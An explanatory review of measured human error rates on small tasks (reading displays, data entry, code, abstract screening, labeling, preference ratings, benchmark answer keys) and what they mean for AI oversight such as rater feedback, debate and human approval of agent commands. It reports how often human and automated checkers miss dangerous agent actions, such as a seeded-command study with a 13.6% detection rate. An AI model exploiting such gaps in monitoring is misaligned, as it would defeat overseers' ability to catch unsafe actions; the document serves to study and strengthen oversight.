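# Human error rates on small judgment tasks and what they imply for the oversight of AI

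## What counts as an error on a small judgment task, and how is it measured?

A human error rate is how often people get an action, an answer or a check wrong. Researchers have measured these rates for decades in fields such as power-plant operation, proofreading, programming and survey interviewing. The rates now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because developers train, test and supervise AI systems partly by asking people very large numbers of small questions and treating the answers as true.

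A *small judgment task* is a question, label or check that one person can settle in seconds or minutes from the material at hand. Examples include deciding whether a photo shows a goldfinch, whether a step in a calculation is right, or whether a program may delete a folder.

Such tasks come up throughout the oversight of AI. During training, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards what these raters prefer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the things that can distort raters' feedback. In testing, people write or confirm the answer key. Even when an AI model does the grading, developers check its grades against human labels, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025)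 assumes are correct. People also approve actions that AI agents propose. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Some more ambitious oversight schemes also rely on small judgments. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human *judge*, the person whose answer the scheme relies on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to one part of the question, and the judge rules only on the last and smallest part. Debate is one method of *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems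 that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. *Factored cognition*, a related idea, divides a large question into small ones for people who each see only their own part. Both methods replace a hard judgment with easy ones, so both depend on how often people get the easy ones wrong. A scheme's *failure budget* is the number or share of wrong judgments it can absorb and still meet its target.

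### Kinds of error

Counting errors requires a *reference answer*, which the person counting treats as correct. The reference answer may be wrong, and some questions may not have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). The paper argues that oversight schemes assume a single person can judge each such question clearly and correctly, yet experts may disagree about this one. An error rate for that question means little until someone decides what would make an answer correct.

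When there is a reference to check against, the simplest measure is the *base error rate*, which *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) defines as the long-run average number of errors per 100 actions. A clerk who mistypes an average of 2 figures in every 100 over many weeks has a base error rate of 2%.

Panko treats checking work separately from doing it because people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. A checker can fail in two ways. The *miss rate* is the share of real errors that the checker doesn't notice. A reviewer who passes 2 of 8 wrong labels has a miss rate of 25% and a detection rate of 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags. A reviewer who flags 5 of 100 correct labels has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The two rates have different denominators, which a single "accuracy" figure obscures.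 If 3 labels in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is 97% accurate but misses every error.

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate usually trade off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both for an automatic checker that stands in for the human approver. Its first stage, tuned to be suspicious, blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, more careful stage re-examines what the first flags. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The false-alarm figure comes from 10,000 real commands and the miss figure from only 52, because real dangerous commands are rare and someone has to find them before misses can be counted. The same scarcity affects nearly every measurement of human checkers. It is also why the 97% approval rate is not an error rate, since nobody can say how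 many approvals were mistakes without knowing how many requests were dangerous.

Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A *random error* varies between people or occasions, so asking again can cancel it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) classified the causes of 161 wrong verdicts out of 953 by human judges. Among the wrong verdicts in debates, 4% involved a judge accidentally picking the wrong answer when they meant to choose the other. A *systematic error* is one that most people make on the same item, so asking again brings back the same mistake. Panko retells a puzzle that comes close to this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of all people answer at once that the ball costs ten cents, when it actually costs five.

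Buhl and colleagues' argument for debate relies heavily on this distinction. They argue that judges' random errors should cancel out over training, so the main concern is systematic error. They expect that showing the human input is good will be among the hardest parts of the argument.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, draw the line more finely. They borrow a model from psychological testing and write each label as a sum:

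observed label = true label + item effect + person effect + occasion effect

Three kinds of error can appear when two annotators each check the same claims twice. An ambiguous claim leads both annotators to the same mistake (item effect). On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one annotator is right both times and the other is wrong both times because they lack the medical knowledge (person effect). On a claim about Venus, one annotator answers correctly the first time and incorrectly the second (occasion effect). Asking the same person again can average out only the occasion effect. Asking other people can also average out the person effect, provided they don't all lack the same knowledge, but it doesn't remove the item effect.

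### Four ways to measure, and their blind spots

*Control questions* are items with known answers, mixed into the work to measure the worker's accuracy. Crowdsourcing companies have used them for years, often calling them "gold questions". *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of controls should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 400 labels, that means 20 controls. A worker with a 5% error rate would get one of them wrong on average, so a test of this size can identify someone who is clicking at random but can't distinguish a 3% error rate from an 8% one. Workers also start to recognize repeated controls if the pool is small.

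A deeper problem is choosing suitable control questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that controls have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the rest of the work. Certainty matters because when people split evenly on a question, nobody can tell a thoughtful answer from a random one. But the two requirements conflict whenever the real work contains doubtful items, and in practice certainty tends to take priority. Controls then measure performance on the clear cases and give almost no information about the doubtful ones. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites research that found highly skewed answer distributions to be the biggest threat to the method. If nearly every correct answer is "fine", a worker can pass by always answering "fine".

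A *seeded error* is a mistake that the experimenter plants to see whether checkers find it. Planting errors solves the scarcity problem. For the study behind its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of these testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%.

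That is a solid measurement of the detection rate, but the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Without one, we can't distinguish vigilance from blanket suspicion, because somebody who refused every request would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, since they worked in an environment built for the study. And seeded errors measure how well people detect the mistakes an experimenter thought to plant, at the frequency the experimenter chose. UK AISI points out that a person auditing AI actions may face a stream that is nearly all harmless, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. A test in which every second item is bad would be a poor guide to how well people do that job.

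In *re-judging by experts*, better-qualified or more careful people review finished answers. This works on natural errors, including kinds that no experimenter would have thought of. Its weakness is that the second judgment becomes the reference, even though it depends on how people are asked for it. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) had three people check labels that they could already see. Two or more of them declined to confirm the label in fewer than 5% of cases. When people had labeled such text from scratch, agreement was much lower, at 16% among three annotators and 26% between two. Perhaps seeing the label swayed the checkers, or perhaps many items have several acceptable labels and the checkers rightly accepted the one they were shown. Either way, people will find fewer errors when they check a visible answer than when they judge the item afresh.

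Even large, careful efforts to recheck labels can disagree about which ones are wrong. ImageNet is a standard collection of labeled photographs, and two teams have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the results on the 48,912 images that had a decided answer. The teams agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of these images. Both found 3,008 labels wrong, but the first team found another 2,402 wrong that the second accepted, and the second found another 4,448 wrong that the first accepted. The second team therefore agreed with only a little over half of the errors the first team found. Guo attributes much of the disagreement to procedure, since one team's annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, while the other's accepted or rejected classes that computer models had proposed.

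The easiest method is to measure *agreement*, which requires no reference answers. Two or more people answer the same questions, and the researcher counts how often their answers match.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two people who each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong agree on 82% of the questions if their mistakes are independent, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they get the same questions wrong, they agree on 100%, though each is still 90% accurate. Agreement of 82% can also come from different error rates, such as when a perfect annotator is paired with one who is wrong 18% of the time.

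Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists its sources as real ambiguity in the language, inconsistent criteria, unclear guidelines, and even the layout of the labeling screen. Two people who disagree about an ambiguous sentence may both be right. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate such cases from errors. They took 500 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and had annotators write a reason for each label. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 label-and-reason pairs was valid. A label counts as an error if its reason is invalid, and otherwise as legitimate variation, even if it is in the minority. The method is sensible but slow, because it took 7,732 extra judgments, and those judgments have their own error rate.

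The choice of statistic adds another complication. Researchers often report a kappa coefficient, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted 100 test questions in one language into two categories. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. These numbers imply that pairs would agree about 85% of the time by chance, as happens when about 92% of the answers fall into the same category. Another coefficient, less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.88 for the same answers. All of these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that agreement can reveal unclear guidelines and systematic differences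 between annotators but does not by itself prove that the annotations are valid.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose a reviewer goes through a set of labels and flags 12% of them as wrong. The true share of wrong labels is probably something else, because the reviewer misses some errors and flags some good labels. Anyone who knows the reviewer's two rates can work backwards. Flags come from wrong labels that the reviewer catches and from right labels that the reviewer flags by mistake:

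flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a reviewer flags 12% of all labels, and is known to catch 75% of wrong labels and wrongly flag 5% of right ones, the true share of wrong labels is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.10. In a set of 1,000 labels, the reviewer would then flag 75 of the 100 wrong labels and 45 of the 900 right ones, for a total of 120, which matches the 12% flagged.

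The raw 12% was close to the true 10%, but partly by luck. More than a third of the flags are false, and the reviewer missed 25 wrong labels. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify the false flags or the missed labels. The direction of the bias also depends on the true error rate. Lee and colleagues show that an AI grader's raw score is too high on one side of a crossing point and too low on the other. This reviewer's flags overstate the error rate when fewer than about 17% of labels are wrong and understate it when more are.

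The formula works only if the detection rate is above the false-alarm rate, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the two rates are equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that its variance grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points when the difference is 0.7 and by ten points when it is 0.1.

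Borrowing the two rates from another setting is even riskier. Fiedler had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. One grader's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.38 on one model's answers but by only 0.09 on the other's. In one subject, correcting both models' scores with the same pair of rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

In the extreme case, a checker flags nothing and the reported error rate is 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI checker of customer transactions, concludes that such a result puts no bound on the true error rate without independent human data.

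### An audit that measured its own annotator

Very few projects that use human labels report their labelers' error rates. Guo's audit, from November 2026, is an exception, and it is small enough to describe in full. It covers "hard" image benchmarks, which builders often make by keeping the pictures that existing classifiers get wrong. A classifier can also be marked wrong because the label is wrong, so this filter may collect bad labels along with hard pictures.

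Guo had one adult volunteer judge 450 items without seeing any model's output. For each image, the volunteer judged whether the benchmark's label was correct, wrong or unclear. The items included 200 images from the ImageNet-A benchmark and 200 from ImageNet-Hard, chosen only from those that ImageNet-Hard had taken from sources other than ImageNet, such as sketches. Another 20 were hidden repeats, each shown at least 50 items after the original. The remaining 30 were control questions, which used ImageNet images on which both earlier relabelings agreed. Half of these had a right label and half had a wrong one.

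The annotator decided 29 of the 30 controls. They raised no false alarms on the 15 right labels but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones, a miss rate of 29%. On the 12 repeats they decided both times, they always gave the same answer. That is what one would expect if the misses came from stable gaps in knowledge or from misleading pictures rather than momentary slips, but 12 repeats are too few to prove it.

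Among the images that the annotator could decide, 41% of the ImageNet-Hard labels and 10% of the ImageNet-A labels looked wrong. With a detection rate of 10 in 14 and no false alarms, the correction amounts to dividing by 0.71:

| Images | Called wrong | Corrected | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 57% | 40–90% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 14% | 7–25% |

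The audit also gives a real example of the correction failing. Two AI judges examined a larger ImageNet-A sample and together flagged 4.0% of the labels. Correcting that figure with the judges' error rates on other image sets gave 0% to 3%, below the 5.8% minimum that earlier work had established by another method. Correcting it with their error rates on ImageNet-A itself, where they had caught 1 of the 14 labels that the annotator called wrong, gave 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%. Guo calls that estimate unstable and reports the human figure instead.

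The annotator's measured error rates are also uncertain. The annotator marked 117 of the 400 benchmark images as unclear but only 1 of the 30 controls, so the controls were evidently easier than the images they were meant to represent, and the miss rate on the benchmark images may well be higher than 29%. The sample is also small, and 4 misses in 14 are compatible with a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%. The finding that the annotator wrongly flagged none of the 15 correct controls is even more fragile. A single wrong flag would have lowered the corrected share from 57% to 53% for ImageNet-Hard and from 14% to 5% for ImageNet-A.

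## How often do people get a simple step, label or question wrong?

People misread about one digital display in a thousand and mistype about three form entries in a thousand. Programmers make mistakes in two to four of every hundred lines of code. The measured error rate is closer to one in ten when people answer a question from a passage or decide whether a study belongs in a review. All of these figures describe people doing a task themselves, not checking finished work.

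The figures come from very different ways of counting, and some of the gap between easy and hard tasks comes from the counting.

### Reading displays and operating controls

The oldest systematic figures come from human reliability analysis, which estimates how much people's mistakes add to the risk of an industrial system. It began in the 1950s with studies of aircraft weapons at Sandia, a US national laboratory, according to Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator. Sandia later applied the approach to nuclear power. The result was a large manual by Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which circulated as a draft before the final edition of 1983. The draft gives error probabilities for a single operator doing one small thing:

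- failing to respond to a lone alarm light: 0.01%
- misreading a digital display: 0.1%
- misreading the needle on a meter: 0.3%
- misreading a graph: 1%
- misreading a printout that tracks many quantities at once: 5%

Writing down a number with more than three digits adds another 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, so an operator who reads a meter and records four digits gets about 0.4% of the entries wrong.

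Design strongly affects how often people get even a small action wrong. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of turning a control the wrong way at 0.05% if the control works as most people expect, and at 5% if it works the opposite way. A labeling screen with its buttons in an unexpected order could plausibly cause the same kind of mistake.

The handbook's numbers are estimates drawn from plant records, simulators, military and industrial data, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. Their ranges are wide, such as 0.5% to 5% for errors in reading a graph. The handbook's stated purpose is to compare designs and make "gross comparisons among plants", so it is more reliable for judging which tasks are harder than for estimating exactly how often people fail at them.

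Later methods provide little independent confirmation. One widely used method starts from an error probability of 1 in 1,000 for an action and 1 in 100 for a diagnosis, but Kelly and Boring note that these values came from Swain's method. In a draft report for the US nuclear regulator, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra acknowledge that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data. They set out to collect measured rates instead.

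The low figures also apply to a particular kind of worker, because many of the best measurements come from simulator sessions in which trained crews have enough time and check one another. Outside such settings, people can get even elementary tasks wrong far more often. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional divers on dry land got 8% of their mental additions wrong.

### Copying data and extracting it

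Clinical trials offer much better evidence on copying, because researchers have to move large numbers of values from paper into databases and sometimes check the result. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, after removing outliers. The share of fields that were wrong was 0.29% when one person typed values from a structured form (95% interval 0.24% to 0.35%) and 6.57% when people had to find the values in patients' medical records (95% interval 5.5% to 7.7%).

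The second rate is about 23 times the first, although both tasks end with someone entering a value in a field. A typist working from a structured form can see what to enter, but someone extracting a diagnosis from a medical record may find it in several places, with different wording and dates, and has to decide which one to record for the study.

The rates behind both averages vary widely, from 0.04% to 6.5% for single typing and from 0.7% to almost 28% for record extraction. Some of this variation comes from how each team counted errors. One team might treat a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while another allows a few days either way. Some teams count empty fields in the total, which lowers the reported error rate. Garza and colleagues report that such choices can change a rate by a factor of two or more. They also suspect that researchers with low error rates were more likely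 to publish them, so the pooled figures are probably too low.

The review also reports how consistently its own reviewer extracted numbers from papers, which is itself a small judgment task. At least a year after the first extraction, the same reviewer went back over a tenth of the papers. Consistency was 97% for the number of fields inspected but only 85% for the number of errors.

Real differences between workplaces also affect error rates. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes four research sites that entered everything twice and compared the two versions. Before correction, the share of wrong values was 0.015% at the best site and 2.12% at the worst, about 140 times as high. An average rate applied to a new group of workers could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

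In the same data, the error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. At one site, Madina Fall, only 0.027% of the values were wrong, but 17% of participants' records contained at least one wrong value, because each record held roughly 790 values. The relevant unit for an oversight scheme is the one it relies on, which may be a single answer or a whole chain of answers.

### Writing code and spreadsheet formulas

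Panko has spent decades compiling error rates from different fields. He concludes that people make mistakes in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing, calculating and programming.

For programming, Panko lists four industrial collections covering around 10,000 code inspections in total. The error rates per line are 1.9%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 3.7%. The highest comes from AT&T and covers 2.5 million lines over eight software releases. Panko took these figures from other publications, and the original teams may have defined an error differently. Inspectors also miss some errors, which lowers the measured rates. But writing one line can involve several decisions, so the rate per decision may be lower than the rate per line.

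Spreadsheet experiments avoid the first of these problems. The experimenter gives people a word problem with a known solution, so every wrong cell can be identified. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone, the average error rate was 3.9% of cells.

That average also combines studies that differ in their participants, tasks and ways of counting errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists many of the early studies, with rates from about 1% to 21%. The 21% comes from 14 experienced developers, but the researchers counted only cells with formulas, and they counted mistakes before the developers could fix them. A rate of 1.1% comes from 17 business students with considerable experience, working on a problem designed to be simple and require no special knowledge. A planner who needs a rate for a new task would do better to look for the most similar study than to use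 3.9%.

Even with low error rates per cell, 51% of the spreadsheets in the experiments listed in 2000 contained an error, though most had only 25 to 50 cells. The people who made them were largely unaware of this. In one experiment, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made a mistake, but 86% had made one. Asking workers how often they make mistakes is therefore no substitute for measuring their error rates.

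### Deciding what to include

A systematic review collects all the research on a question, usually a medical one. Reviewers search databases, read thousands of abstracts and decide whether each study might qualify. They spend about 0.9 minutes on each abstract and answer yes or no. Screening abstracts is probably the closest well-measured equivalent of the small judgments in AI oversight, since the reviewer applies written criteria to a short text that may not fully show whether the study qualifies.

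*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews from one US center. The 85 reviewers made 278,934 decisions, with two people independently screening each abstract. The error rate was 10.76%, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 14.1%. It ranged from about 6% to 21% across medical fields.

Here an error means a decision that disagreed with the final list of included studies. Only 5.48% of the abstracts led to a study on that list, so a reviewer who rejected every abstract unread would have had an error rate of about 5.5%, half that of the real reviewers.

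The published averages also allow a rough estimate of which mistakes people made. At this center, an abstract went forward if either reviewer accepted it, so a wrong rejection could come to light only if the other reviewer had accepted it. Visible wrong rejections can be at most one of the two decisions on each included study, or about 2.7% of all decisions. The remaining 8 percentage points, around three quarters of all errors, must be wrong acceptances. Many of these were probably sensible, because reviewers generally try to err on the side of inclusion and an abstract may leave out the detail that later disqualifies the study. Wang and colleagues also say that some errors may not be the reviewers' fault.

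The 10.76% figure overstates carelessness, but it also omits the errors that would do the most damage to a review. If both reviewers wrongly rejected a study, it was dropped and nobody could count the mistake.

*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarizes three studies that measured missed studies and wrongly accepted ones separately, with groups of 4, 12 and 58 reviewers, many of them students. Individual reviewers missed between 10% and 53% of the eligible studies and wrongly accepted between 0% and 27% of the others.

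### Labels, short questions and human baselines

AI developers have measured how well people label data and answer questions mainly to check their own data and to get a *human baseline*, a score to compare a model against.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers whether one sentence was true, possibly true or false given another. Five people labeled each of 56,951 pairs, and the majority label became the reference. Individual labels matched it 89% of the time, which suggests an error rate of 11%. But each person's own label counted toward the majority, which raises the match rate, and a mistake that most of the five made would count as correct.

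In *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), annotators answered yes-or-no questions from short passages. Three of the researchers relabeled 110 of the questions and discussed any they disagreed on. The annotators' answers matched the researchers' labels 90% of the time. The researchers judged five of the 11 mismatches to be real misunderstandings of the passage and six to be debatable. The error rate was therefore about 5%, or 10% if debatable answers count as errors.

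Scoring rules can inflate the error rate further. In *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), people answered questions by marking a phrase in a paragraph. One person's phrase exactly matched another's only 77% of the time, but most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words. The 23% mismatch rate therefore overstates how often people were wrong.

The best-known human baseline comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), people chose up to five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and an answer counted as correct if any of their choices matched the label. One person practiced on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong. Another practiced on 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong.

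People later quoted the 5.1% error rate as "human performance", though it describes one diligent person. About a quarter of that person's errors came from not realizing that the right category was an option, and more than a third from failing to tell similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog. Both reflect missing knowledge rather than slips. The labels themselves are also unreliable. In Guo's comparison of two relabeling efforts, both teams rejected the original label for about 6% of the ImageNet validation images, so a 5% error rate measured against those labels is a poor guide to how often the person was wrong about the picture.

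Recent criticism goes beyond ImageNet. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices and found widespread shortcomings. The details matter, as the examples above show, because a baseline may describe one expert, an average crowd worker or the majority vote of five people, and these can differ by more than the gap between a person and a model. For oversight, the average individual is usually the right starting point, unless five people will actually answer every question.

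### Choosing the better AI answer

When people compare two answers from an AI model, there is often no reference answer, so researchers report how often people choose the same one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

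More expertise and more time don't necessarily raise agreement. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing finished work from their own occupations, such as reports and presentations, agreed about 71% of the time. These comparisons were much larger than small judgment tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to agreement on small tasks.

Agreement does put a limit on accuracy, but a weak one. Suppose that one of two answers really is better and that raters must choose. Whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Averaged over the two raters,

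error rate = ½ × share of disagreements + share of cases where both are wrong

The raters agree on 72.6% of comparisons and disagree on 27.4%, so their average error rate is at least 13.7%. If they are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, it is 16.4%. But if both tend to be impressed by long, confident answers, and this leads them both to choose the worse answer in 20% of comparisons, their average error rate could be 33.7% with the same level of agreement.

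The calculation also assumes that one answer is better. If the choice is partly a matter of taste, such as between a shorter answer and a more thorough one, the error rate could be below even 13.7%.

### Why the rates rise

When someone copies a number, the correct answer is in plain view, so the mistakes are mostly slips of the eye or hand, and these are rare. Xing and colleagues looked for the lowest error rates people achieve when nothing in particular makes the task harder. These were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for noticing a signal or carrying out an action, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for understanding a situation, and about 1 in 100 for making a decision. The figure for decisions rests on only a few data points, and the tasks that tested understanding usually had complications. Still, the error rates rank in the same order as in the older handbooks, and these ones come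 from measurements.

Tasks that require inference also produce errors that aren't slips. In one of the spreadsheet experiments that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell. In another, the problem said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall. Many participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day. Omissions made up 53% of all errors, and mechanical errors only 3%. People who make logic errors or omissions have usually typed everything correctly and don't notice anything wrong.

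When a judgment is contested, an answer can differ from the reference answer without being clearly wrong. Six of the 11 mismatches in *BoolQ* were debatable, and many "wrong" acceptances in abstract screening were reasonable given what the abstract said. Greater care can reduce slips and some faults of reasoning, but it can't settle a question that the instructions leave open. The measured error rates for such tasks therefore include both mistakes and legitimate disagreement, and few studies report how much of each.

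When a scheme breaks a hard question into easy ones, the error rates near 0.1% apply only if the small questions resemble reading a number from a display. A short question can be as open to interpretation as a long one, and if the small questions still require interpretation, a rate between 5% and 15% is a more realistic starting assumption.

| Task | Error rate | Sample | How researchers measured it |
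|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a digital display | 0.1% | Single plant operator; no single sample | Estimate by Swain and Guttmann from mixed data and expert opinion |
| Typing a value from a form | 0.29% of fields | Pooled clinical studies, 1978–2008 | Comparison with a source or another record (Garza and colleagues) |
| Writing a line of code | 1.9–3.7% | Four industrial collections, about 10,000 inspections | Errors found in inspections, compiled by Panko |
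| Filling in a spreadsheet cell | 3.9% | 967 people in 14 experiments | Comparison with known solutions, compiled by Panko |
| Naming the object in a photograph, with five guesses | 5.1% and 12.0% | Two people; 1,500 and 258 images | Match with the ImageNet label (Russakovsky and colleagues) |
| Finding a value in a medical record | 6.57% of fields | Pooled clinical studies, 1978–2008 | Comparison with a source or another record (Garza and colleagues) |
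| Answering a yes-or-no question from a passage | 10%, about half of it debatable | 110 questions | Relabeling by three researchers (Clark and colleagues) |
| Accepting or rejecting a study from its abstract | 10.76% | 85 reviewers, 278,934 decisions | Comparison with the final list of studies (Wang and colleagues) |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 11% | 56,951 sentence pairs | Comparison with the majority of five labels (Bowman and colleagues) |
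| Choosing the better of two AI answers | At least 13.7%, if one is truly better | Labelers for InstructGPT | Half the rate of disagreement (from Ouyang and colleagues' figures) |

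## How many errors remain in published labels and answer keys?

Published test sets contain errors even though developers usually have several people label each item or have a specialist review each question before publication. In ten widely used test sets, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, people who rechecked the answers disputed between 15% and 29% of them, depending on which questions they checked and what they counted as an error.

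A wrong answer key does more damage than one person's wrong answer, because it marks every correct response to that question as a mistake.

### How an audit works

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors usually use software to find the labels that may be wrong. One or more models answer every item, and people recheck the items where the models' answers differ from the published label. Dividing the number of confirmed errors by the number of items in the whole set gives an error rate for the set.

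Confirmed errors as a share of all items normally give a minimum error rate, since nobody checked the items the software didn't flag. The share of flagged items that turn out to be wrong is usually far higher, but it measures how accurately the software flags errors. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions. Most of their models disagreed with the published answer on 1,140 questions. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these, confirmed 238 as label errors and rejected 653 as false alarms. The confirmed errors are 23.8% of the questions examined, a figure the researchers warn against reading as the benchmarks' error rate. They are 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, and the true error rate could be well above that.

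A random sample avoids the problem. If people recheck 200 items drawn at random and find 20 wrong, then about 10% of the whole set is wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The drawback is that people must recheck many more items when errors are rare. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, 200 checks will turn up about two errors, too few for a useful estimate. With either method, the people rechecking also make mistakes, so the result still needs the correction for an imperfect checker.

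### Ten standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, carried out the first systematic audit across many datasets. Their software used a model's predictions to estimate how often items of one class carry the label of another, such as tigers labeled as cheetahs, and therefore how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model gave a different label the largest lead in probability over the published one.

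Five crowd workers independently reviewed each flagged item that the team selected for checking. They saw clear examples of the published class and of the class the model preferred, then said whether the item belonged to the first class, the second, both or neither. The team counted the published label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

| Test set | Items | Flagged | Checked flags confirmed | Errors as a share of all items |
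|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news (text) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (audio) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB (text) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (text) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
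| CIFAR-100 (images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (images) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

The two largest sets had too many flagged items to check them all, so the team checked a sample from each. For QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, workers checked 2,500 flagged drawings and confirmed 1,870 errors, or 74.8%. Applying that rate to all 6.8 million flagged drawings gives about 5.1 million errors, or 10.12% of the collection. This estimate is valid because it applies the rate only to flagged drawings, the same group the sample came from.

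On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked, but the share ranged from 15% to 90%, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of errors. For example, software flagged 22% of CIFAR-100 and 1.5% of AudioSet, a fifteenfold difference, but the confirmed error rates differ only by a factor of four.

There is direct evidence that the 5.8% figure for ImageNet is too low. The two relabeling efforts that Guo compared rejected about 11% and 15% of the original labels, without relying on a list of suspected errors.

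The confirmed errors also include many items with no clear right answer. A majority of workers preferred the model's label on 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, said both labels applied on 597 and said neither did on 293. No answer won a majority on the other 598. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority for any answer. The other 173 had a clear alternative label, and counting only those as errors would lower the IMDB error rate from 2.9% to 0.7%. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections were occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on them.

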